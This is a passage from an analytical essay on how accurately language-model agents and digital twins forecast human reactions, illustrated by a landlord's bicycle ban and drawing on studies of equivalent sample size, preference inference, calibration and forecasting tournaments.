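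More replies of the same kind wouldn't help. With 100 objections in 1,200 replies, every starting belief in the table would give an expected number close to 17, with a fairly narrow range, but the forecast could still be wrong by a factor of two or three. The agent would learn more by picking 12 tenants at random and making sure they all answer.

### Pretraining as a source of prior knowledge

A language model starts with expectations about how people react, rather than a uniform prior. To predict the next word well during pretraining, it has to learn regularities in people's reactions, such as that bans annoy people more than repairs do. An agent built on the model therefore starts with something like the table's imaginary replies. But nobody knows how many it has or whether they come from people like these tenants, and the model's stated confidence is not a dependable guide.

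*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets out conditions under which a model's average predictions would be as accurate as estimates from human subjects. According to the paper, a good match on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a good match on another. So we need to measure the value of pretraining separately for each kind of forecast.

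The equivalent sample size does this, and the economists Gao, Han and Liang define it formally in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*. Let *e*(LLM) be the language model's average error across the population. Let *e*(*N*) be the average error that an ordinary statistical method would have after training on *N* randomly chosen people from that population. The equivalent sample size is then:

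$$N^* = \min\{N : e(N) \leq e(\text{LLM})\}$$

The economists Gao, Han and Liang tested GPT-4 on the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. For each respondent, they wrote a short description that included age, state, job, education, religion and health, and asked GPT-4 to answer as that person. They gave it no examples from the survey. The 2021 data came out after GPT-4's training had ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. For comparison, they trained a regression that drops unhelpful predictors and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on more and more respondents.

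| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Worth at least (regression) | Worth at least (random forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | 676 people | 590 people |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 59 people | 41 people |
| Hourly wage | typically $12.50 off | 20 people | 17 people |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 person | 1 person |

With 95% confidence, GPT-4's knowledge was worth at least about 600 observations for home ownership and at least about 20 for wages.

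An error rate alone isn't enough to judge how much a model knows. GPT-4 had similar error rates when predicting smoking and home ownership, but its predictions were worth as much as data from hundreds of people for home ownership and possibly nothing for smoking. This is probably because most respondents don't smoke, so a method that guesses "no" for nearly everyone is already right most of the time.

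The equivalent sample size depends on the language model, the prompt, the prediction problem and the statistical method used for comparison. A poor statistical method needs more data to match the language model, which makes the model look more knowledgeable. A large equivalent sample size also doesn't imply accurate forecasts. If most of the variation in an outcome is unpredictable, extra data help the statistical method very little, so a language model with a tiny advantage could be worth thousands of observations and still be wrong about most people who differ from the average.

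GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may contain more knowledge. I expect the variation between outcomes to persist more than the exact numbers, because some facts about people are much easier to infer from text than others.

In the building example, an agent with 12 replies can't compute the equivalent sample size, because that requires a large set of real outcomes for the same kind of problem. At best, it could borrow a figure from someone who had studied bans in many other buildings.

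### How many respondents a simulation is worth

For group totals, a more useful measure is how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the result looks more precise than it is. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) study this in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*

An agent could have a language model play 10,000 tenants and count the objections. The count would have almost no random error, but it would measure how the simulated tenants behave, and the real ones may differ. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the true rate of "yes" answers is 40% and the model's rate is 60%. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 40%, but from about 18 answers on, it is too narrow. The interval wrongly leaves out the uncertainty about the true rate, as does the forecast of 17 objectors with a standard deviation of 4.

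Their remedy uses similar questions that real people have already answered. For each question, they compute an interval from one simulated answer, then from two, three and so on, and check whether each interval contains the real average. They then choose the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still rarely miss the real average, and use that number for the new question.

Huang and colleagues show that, after a scaling correction, this number can be read as an estimate of group size, as if each query to the model were answered by one member of a fixed group of real people. Six randomly chosen people would typically miss a true rate of 40% by about 20 percentage points, so a model that typically misses by that much is as informative as about six respondents, however many times someone queries it.

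In a test of eight models on 385 opinion questions and 412 school mathematics questions, the intervals missed about as often as intended or less. The number of people a model could stand in for varied a lot between models and between the two subjects. But the mathematical guarantee is weak when there are few comparison questions. With 100 of them, an interval meant to be right 95% of the time is only guaranteed to be right about 81% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the old ones, so it wouldn't cover a forecast about a bicycle ban based on reactions to repair notices.

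The two measures can give very different numbers for the same model. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 15% of tenants object to bans but cannot predict which ones. Huang and colleagues' method could rate it as equivalent to hundreds of respondents for estimating the vote, while Gao, Han and Liang's measure could be very low when applied to predicting whether each tenant objects. The model could help a landlord who is worried about a vote, but not one who wants to talk to likely objectors in advance.

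Neither figure automatically applies to treatment effects, because the difference between two fairly accurate forecasts can still be badly wrong. Gao, Han and Liang therefore extend their definition to treatment effects by asking the model for the effect directly.

### The same choices, different goals

So far, the unknown has been a single number, the rate of objection. A forecaster may also want to know why people behave as they do, to predict what they will do when something changes. Having few observations makes this harder too, but some of the difficulty would remain even with unlimited observations.

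Suppose a tenant has never objected to a notice. She may not mind what the landlord does, or she may mind a great deal but never read notices. Her record fits both explanations. But if the landlord announces the ban by knocking on doors, she will accept it under the first explanation and may be furious under the second.

People's actions depend on what they want and how they pursue it, including the mistakes they make. A forecaster who sees only the actions can explain them with different combinations of wants and ways of pursuing them. This is an example of underdetermination, where the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

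*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) addresses this problem in a general form. It describes a person by a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

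One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, has concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards, and wants him to enjoy a big win. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites. But if Bob accidentally showed her a losing hand, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted him to win.

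More observations would distinguish the two Alices, but they can't solve the general problem of inferring goals from behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any goals, because a planner could ignore the goals and simply produce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the goals remain undetermined even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair can be:

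- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs the observed behaviour.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Any pair of planner and goals that fits the behaviour can be used to generate it, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd pairs. So none of the absurd pairs can be much longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a sensible account of someone also leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who is fairly good at getting what she wants from one who wants the opposite and is fairly bad at getting it.

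Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. I find this less convincing. Human behaviour is complicated too, so the sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the absurd accounts would be only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity would give the sensible one little advantage.

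### Do modest assumptions solve the problem?

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. For example, we assume that someone who runs for a bus wants to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for a machine to infer people's goals too.

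Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person plans close to optimally or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. The simulated people were programs that moved through small mazes containing rewards and penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others imitated people who are short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network had to learn both how each program planned and what its goals were.

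Shah and colleagues scored the inferred goals by the share of the available reward someone would earn by pursuing them. That share averaged about 86% when the network started by assuming near-optimal planning and then adjusted, but 2.6% when it started without that assumption. Assuming perfect planning throughout resulted in 67%, mostly because this approach failed badly with some of the programs that acted partly at random.

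So a modest assumption made a very large difference, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. For programs that planned perfectly, an exact planning method recovered goals worth 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. The experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, none of them from humans. It supports the view that assumptions can make up for what behaviour can't reveal, but it doesn't show that 12 replies would be enough to do this.

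A pretrained language model may already have absorbed many of the assumptions people share, since people often explain each other's motives in writing. Those assumptions would help the agent dismiss absurd explanations, such as that the tenants enjoy being told what to do, but wouldn't help much in choosing between two ordinary ones, such as that the tenants don't mind the instructions or that they haven't read them.

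### Which forecasts the ambiguity harms

The same experiment shows that a system can predict behaviour relatively well without identifying the goals behind it. Shah and colleagues also moved the walls of the mazes, kept the rewards where they were, and checked how well each version predicted the programs' next moves. The version with no starting assumption had inferred the goals almost completely wrong, but it predicted moves better than the version that started from near-optimal planning. For programs that planned perfectly, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the other version. The gap was similar for short-sighted and overconfident programs.

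This problem therefore has little effect on forecasts of ordinary behaviour in familiar situations. The agent can forecast how many tenants will object to another repair notice without knowing why they usually accept, because every explanation that fits the record leads to about the same forecast. By the same reasoning, a digital twin (a language model that answers as one particular person) could predict that person's answers without the right account of their motives.

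The ambiguity does more harm when the forecast is about a change that affects goals and habits differently. If the landlord sends a reminder, explains the ban in person or makes objecting easier, a tenant who doesn't mind the ban will still do nothing, while one who hadn't read the notice may object. This difference shows up in behaviour, so the right observations can detect it. For example, the agent could send a reminder about the next notice to a few randomly chosen tenants and see whether they object more often than the others.

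Behaviour alone can never establish what the tenants really want. This matters if the landlord asks the agent to find a rule the tenants would be happy with, rather than one they won't object to. An agent that assumes tenants are happy when they don't object could forecast the number of objections perfectly and still choose a rule that most tenants hate.

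## Why forecasts come out overconfident

An agent that misunderstands its tenants would do less harm if it knew how little it understood. But several mechanisms make forecasts more confident than they should be. Some of them affect any forecaster, and others come from the way language models work. (An agent that compares many possible notices and sends the one with the rosiest forecast adds a further bias, but that one comes from the choice.)

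### More data can make a wrong model more certain

With enough data, Bayesian updating, the method that gave the landlord a one in four chance of a vote, will usually find the right description of the tenants if the forecaster has considered it. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when the right description is missing, the forecaster still becomes almost certain of a false one, whichever is closest to the truth in the sense of making the data least surprising on average.

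Suppose 10% of tenants object to notices, but the agent considers only two possible rates, 5% and 20%, and initially thinks they are equally likely. After 100 replies with 10 objections, its odds are five to one in favour of 5%. After 1,000 replies with 100 objections, they are about nine million to one. Updating doesn't reveal that both rates are wrong, because it only compares them with each other.

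Few forecasters would consider only two rates, but many assume that people decide independently. Suppose the 200 tenants live on 20 staircases, ten to each. Neighbours talk, so the tenants on a staircase either all object to a notice or all accept it, with a 10% chance that they object. The agent allows for every possible rate of objection, but it assumes that each tenant decides independently.

This agent will eventually learn the right rate, and it will correctly expect 20 objections. But the standard deviation of the total is 13.4, and the agent will think it is 4.2. A vote needs 40 objections, or four staircases, and the chance of that is 13%. The agent's own estimate, if it starts by treating all rates as equally likely, depends on how many replies it has seen:

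| Replies so far | Agent's estimate of the chance of a vote |
|---|---|
| 12, with 1 objection | 25% |
| 200, with 20 objections | 0.3% |
| Unlimited, with 10% objecting | 1 in 60,000 |

With 12 replies, the agent's uncertainty about the rate happened to offset its mistake about the neighbours. More replies removed that uncertainty but didn't correct the mistake. Once the agent knows the rate, its 80% range is 15 to 25 objections, but the actual number will be in that range only 29% of the time.

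A statistician could fix this model by adding a parameter for how much neighbours agree, and could estimate it roughly from replies to several notices. But someone has to think of adding it first, and real tenants will differ from the model in other ways that nobody has thought of.

Agents built on language models don't usually do these calculations explicitly, but they can become too certain in a similar way. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three months of news one day at a time and had them forecast 330 events. Some agents began to treat explanations and lessons from their own notes as established facts, and then made overconfident mistakes.

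### A thousand answers from one model

Simulating more tenants reduces random error, but not the errors that all of a model's answers share. For example, if a model learned about tenants mostly from online complaints, every simulated tenant will be a bit too likely to object.

Suppose the errors of any two answers have a correlation of *ρ*. Then *n* answers are worth only this many independent ones:

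$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1 between answers, 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 10 independent ones, and even a million would provide no more than 10. If 180 of 1,000 simulated tenants object, the standard error of the estimated rate is then 12 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if the answers were independent. In the extreme case of the staircases, ten tenants who always agree provide only as much information as one.

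Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the simulated answers alone, because an error they all share doesn't show up as differences between them. The calculation also requires real answers to similar questions, which Huang and colleagues used to estimate how many people a model is worth.

Combining models should help to the extent that they make different mistakes. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems ("bots"), found in spring 2026 that a team of the two best bots did better than the best one alone. Teams of up to about ten did similarly well, and larger ones did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports more extreme results, with a team of the ten best bots almost matching a team of human professionals and a team of all 274 bots finishing far behind the professionals.

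Weak bots probably explain most of that decline. Shared errors may explain why adding more good bots stopped helping so early. When Metaculus surveyed outside developers after the spring tournament, the ten best-placed respondents had all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5, nine of them GPT-5.4.

Copies of one model can also come to agree without becoming more accurate. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 together and let each see the group's combined forecast. They told the copies in the prompt that their score would depend on improving on the group's forecast, but the copies' forecasts still moved towards each other. These forecasts were about as accurate as those from copies that worked alone.

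### Stated confidence is generated text

When asked how sure it is, a language model generates a number the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees good calibration. The same applies when a model plays a tenant and states that tenant's chance of objecting. Researchers can sometimes use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, such as "yes" and "no", instead, but these can be badly calibrated too.

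Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this training on multiple-choice exam questions. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised calibration error by 13 points. One explanation from earlier research is that this training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

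Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They took a question and one of its four possible answers, put the answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on how they asked, when the answer seemed to come from the model. Only one of the four answers to each question could be right, so the models' confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers seemed to be the models' own, and to between 135% and 243% when they seemed to be the user's.

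The six models were small to medium-sized, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, but GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. All the questions had factual answers, so we don't know how large the bias is for forecasts of human reactions. It would still be a sensible precaution for an agent to have its forecasts checked in a separate conversation that presents them as someone else's.

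### Hard questions and easy ones

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

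To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also had to estimate the chance that their guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables gave the correct chance. The models' average confidence was 34% for guesses within one year, where the correct figure was 10%, and 80% for guesses within 20 years, where the correct figure was 92%.

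Confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the question. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. If a forecaster's confidence stays near 70% whatever the question, it will be too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones, even if the forecaster has no general tendency to be overconfident. Many forecasts of human reactions are hard, so we should expect overconfidence to be more common than underconfidence.

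The five models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy questions. They averaged 53.5% confidence, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. The other six averaged 66.5% confidence, with a 52.8% chance of being right. Nearly all newer models reason this way, so the 88% and 79% figures may make current systems look worse than they are. But the reasoning models may have had an advantage here, since any of the models could have seen public life tables in training, and no such table exists for bicycle bans.

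A test on real reactions gave a worse result, though with much weaker models. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) used likes and dislikes of readers' comments on a Luxembourgish news site. The models were given between 3 and 72 of a user's earlier reactions and predicted the next one. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 53.6% of the time. A baseline that used only the share of likes among those earlier reactions was right 59.0% of the time.

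The model gave its wrong answers a mean probability of 0.72, almost as high as the 0.75 it gave its right ones. Its Brier score was 0.294, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. It was still slightly better than the baseline at ranking likes above dislikes. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model was less accurate but better calibrated.

Schwager and colleagues tested only this one family of small models for calibration, on one website and mostly in a language with few speakers. The models also didn't have access to the articles people were commenting on. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a stronger commercial model, was right 68.7% of the time, but its provider doesn't release the probabilities needed to check its calibration.

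### AI forecasters on real-world questions

The best evidence that AI systems can avoid gross overconfidence comes from forecasts of real events. The leading systems search the news, collect historical rates, run several models and combine the results, rather than just asking a language model for a number.

Metaculus has ten professional forecasters compete against a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, which is like giving each actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. In the summer results, which Wilson published on 1 December, they averaged −0.26, which is like a probability 0.3% lower. Chance could easily explain either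 of the last two gaps. The four best individual forecasters in the summer were still human, but AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a similar comparison called ForecastBench. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

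Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest, but the Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and has planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

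A more important objection for the tenants' case is that ForecastBench shows participants the current market price for each market question, which is already a crowd's forecast. Nobody runs a betting market on whether tenants will object to a bicycle ban. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and that none beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this doesn't make the comparison with them unfair. But without the price, ForecastBench's own basic language-model entries scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1, and they would have scored about 71 by copying it.

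A good overall score is indirect evidence of good calibration. Metaculus's scoring rule penalizes overconfidence heavily, so a badly overconfident team could match the professionals only by being much better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. But good systems can still be too confident on hard questions. A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that AI agents now forecast almost as well as skilled humans but are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

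Goel and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in GPT-5.5, the best of the five models they tested, though it is no longer among the newest. Their questions were hard because agents had to come up with the possible answers themselves, and GPT-5.5's top answer was right only 25% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave a probability of at least 50% to 27.4% of its wrong final answers, or about 68 answers. It had about 82 right answers in total, so even if it had given all of them a probability of at least 50%, only 55% of its answers at that level would have been right. To be well calibrated, it would have needed nearly all of those probabilities to be close to 50%, but 23 of the wrong answers had a probability of 75% or more.

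### How close these questions are to the tenants' case

Many of the questions in these tests are about human decisions. In *FutureSim*, 57% were about politics, diplomacy or war, and another 23% about sport. ForecastBench and Metaculus mix such questions with others about prices, temperatures and economic statistics. AI systems can therefore forecast at least some human behaviour well.

But these are mostly public events, with plenty of news coverage and a long history of similar cases. An agent can look up how often governments fall after losing a budget vote, but not how the people on staircase C feel about their landlord. Goel and colleagues' comparison with prediction markets gives a small hint that this matters. GPT-5.5 was sometimes ahead of the market, for example on the Super Bowl winner. It did relatively badly on the Grammy awards and a British by-election, which both depend on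 adding up many people's preferences, but two questions are too few to establish a pattern.

The landlord's question is also conditional, because it asks what will happen if the agent sends a particular notice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Success in tournaments is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can choose between notices than that it can forecast the news.

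### Why frequent scoring helps

Tournament forecasters often learn how their forecasts turned out. In the spring tournament, Metaculus scored bots on 297 questions they had answered in just over three months, enough for a developer to check a bot's calibration.

Moderate overconfidence is hard to detect from few results. Suppose a forecaster says 80% but is right only 70% of the time. After 20 forecasts, it will typically have been right 14 times, but a calibrated forecaster would get 14 or fewer right about one time in five. After 200 forecasts, it will typically have been right 140 times. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than one time in a thousand, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. An agent that forecast tenants' response to one notice a month would need almost 17 years to collect 200 results. Counting each tenant's reply as a separate result wouldn't solve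 this, because neighbours influence each other's replies.

AI developers can test a system on past events, a shortcut that human forecasters lack. They give it only the information available before an event, see what it forecasts, change its instructions and run it again. This lets them collect years of results quickly, but the system would look much better than it is if it could see later information. When Goel and colleagues tried a commercial search engine with a date filter, a search limited to January 2026 returned a page with the results of an Olympic race held in February.

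Scores are also useless if the system doesn't change in response to them. Goel and colleagues started several agents with the weakest agent's poor initial forecasts and told them their scores as events occurred. The scores were negative, which is worse than making no forecasts. Most agents improved, but none reached zero over the three months.

Retraining on the results worked much better in the Luxembourgish test. Schwager and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 57,185 reactions from 3,247 users, then tested it on different users. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.8%, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.006. But the new users were reacting to the same kind of comments on the same website, so the result doesn't show whether the model would stay calibrated elsewhere.

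The landlord's agent has far fewer than 57,000 results, but a few are enough to detect a large error. If it wrongly assumes that neighbours on the same staircase decide independently of each other, its 80% ranges will typically miss the result for three or four of the first five notices. A calibrated forecaster would miss three or more out of five only about 6% of the time, so the agent would have good reason to doubt its model within half a year.

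## How well AI systems predict particular individuals

If the landlord wants to talk to the likely objectors before announcing the bicycle ban, the agent needs a separate forecast for each tenant. Researchers have tested such forecasts with digital twins, which are language models given a lot of information about a person and asked to answer as that person. The results of two large studies seem to conflict on how much this information helps. In one, predictions based on more than 500 of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than predictions based on a few demographic facts. In the other, interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and people's consistency with their own earlier answers.

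### Twins built from 500 answers

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions over about two and a half hours. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included classic experiments on biases in judgement. The researchers gave a language model all the answers except those to the experiments and a pricing survey, and had it predict those.

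The twins scored 71.7% for accuracy, and random answers scored 59.2%. When the people answered the same questions again a few weeks later, their new answers matched their old ones with 81.7% accuracy. The twins therefore got only 56% of the way from random answers to the people's own consistency. Dividing the twins' score by the people's gives 88%, but that ratio doesn't account for the accuracy of random answers.

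Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test. They invited the same panel back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered as each participant. To see what the personal data added, they also ran the model with less information:

| What the forecast used | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
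|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the distance is one step out of six, so the accuracy is 0.833. Random answers score well on this measure because an answer close to the person's still gets most of the credit. If people use all seven points equally often, random answers score 0.62 on average, and answering 4 every time scores 0.71.

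The twins' score of 0.748 is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The model achieved about 88% of their improvement over random answers without any facts about the person, so that much came from its general knowledge of how people respond. The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 could easily be due to chance.

The personal data helped more with correlation than with accuracy. Peng and colleagues calculated correlation across people, separately for each outcome, to measure whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. Correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins based on all the data might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the twins based on all the data are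 in the right order.

A correlation of 0.20 is still low. Suppose 10% of the 200 tenants will object, and the agent's forecasts correlate at 0.20 with how inclined each tenant is to object. If both follow a bell curve, about two of the ten tenants ranked most likely to object will do so, compared with one in ten picked at random.

Peng and colleagues also compared averages. For a typical outcome, the average for the twins differed from the average for the people by 0.352 standard deviations. The average of *n* randomly chosen people has a mean squared error of 1/*n* in these units, and 0.352² is about 0.12, so they estimate that a panel of twins is about as accurate as 10 people. This estimate is slightly too high, because the exact figure is 8 and because squaring an average error understates the average squared error. The average of ten people would typically be off by only about 0.25 standard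 deviations, and the average of about five would be off by 0.352.

Adding more twins wouldn't help, because they share the same errors. In Toubia and colleagues' data, for example, about 45% of people supported deporting more immigrants who were in the country illegally, but only 26% of their twins did.

The low correlation could be due to the model or the data. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any version was 0.23. They also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with data from 650 people. So the 500 answers probably contained little information about how people would respond to the new questions, although a better method might have found more.

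### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives, work, health and politics. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers first built their simulations with GPT-4o, then rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5 for the November 2026 version of the paper.

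| What the forecast used | Same answer as the person (survey) | Average error (games, scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 0.39 |
| The most common answer, or the average | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

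On the survey, Park and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct. By this measure, predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using interviews and survey answers together added 12 points. This made the predictions about as accurate as those of a conventional model trained on about 840 other participants' answers to the same question (72.6%).

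After the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy was still 67.1%. A landlord's agent might therefore learn a good deal from a 20- or 30-minute conversation.

Some survey answers were stated in the interviews or could be inferred from them. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something the interviewer had asked. For a sample of 200 people, Claude Opus 5.5 then classified about 10% of the answers to the remaining questions as stated in the transcripts and another 31% as implied. For example, one person said they had been on disability benefits for about 17 years, so they presumably had no supervisor at work. Inferring such answers is useful, but it isn't the same as forecasting a reaction to something new. When the answer was neither stated nor implied, simulations based on interviews were still about five points more accurate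 than those based on demographics.

In the economic games, participants decided, for example, how much of $5 to share with a stranger or how much of $4 to put into a common pot. Even with personal data, no simulation predicted these choices meaningfully better than guessing the average choice for everyone. People's own earlier choices predicted them better than any simulation did, so the choices were not simply random. But no participant said in the interview how they would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

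### Do the models know how sure to be?

In an appendix, Park and colleagues report how accurate the model's probabilities were. They asked it for the probability of each possible survey answer for 200 participants and calculated its Brier score, which measures the error in probability forecasts. They compared this with the score of a baseline that gives every participant the same probabilities, based on how common each answer is in the sample. The model's score was 28% better than the baseline's with interviews and survey answers, 21% better with interviews alone and 3% better with demographics.

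All three sets of probabilities were well calibrated. The average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was at most 0.0014, or a typical gap of about four percentage points. The simulations based on demographics had the smallest gap, about one point, but their probabilities barely differed from one person to the next.

This calibration is much better than that of the small models in the Luxembourgish test, and it suggests that a strong current model's confidence can reflect how little information it has about someone. The General Social Survey was a favourable case, though. It has run since 1972 and its results are public, so the model could have learned roughly how common each answer is, as with the life tables.

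### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers calculated correlations. Park and colleagues' main figures for personality and the games are correlations across questions, within each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people. Suppose every tenant minds a ban more than a rent rise, and a rent rise more than a repair. A forecaster who knows only this would make predictions that correlate very highly with each tenant's reactions. But the forecaster couldn't tell which tenants mind the ban most, so the correlation across people would be zero.

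Park and colleagues also report correlations across people in their appendix, and the difference is large:

| Interview simulations | Across questions, within a person | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Economic games | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The correlation across people is even lower than Peng and colleagues' 0.20 for the games, but much higher for the survey. With interviews and survey answers, it was 0.64 for questions with ordered answers and 0.76 for yes-or-no questions. These estimates correct for the coarseness of the answer options, so they are somewhat higher than ordinary correlations. If the agent's forecasts correlated at 0.64 with the tenants' inclinations, about five of the ten tenants at the top of its list would object, compared with two at 0.20.

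The choice of model doesn't explain the gap either. Park and colleagues ran all their simulations on both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5, the newer model, was about four points more accurate on the survey whatever information it had. Adding interviews and survey answers to demographics raised accuracy by almost the same amount with both models, 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Opus 5.5. A stronger model would probably have raised the scores of Peng and colleagues' twins, but it might have raised the scores of the versions without personal data by as much.

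Personal data most likely helped Park and colleagues' model more than Peng and colleagues' because the data were more closely related to the questions. Park and colleagues' model could predict someone's view of sex before marriage from their view of sex between teenagers, which they had given in the same survey. Peng and colleagues' model had to predict reactions to a hiring algorithm from personality scores and reasoning tests. Personal data were also useless in Park and colleagues' study when they were equally remote from the question, as in the games.

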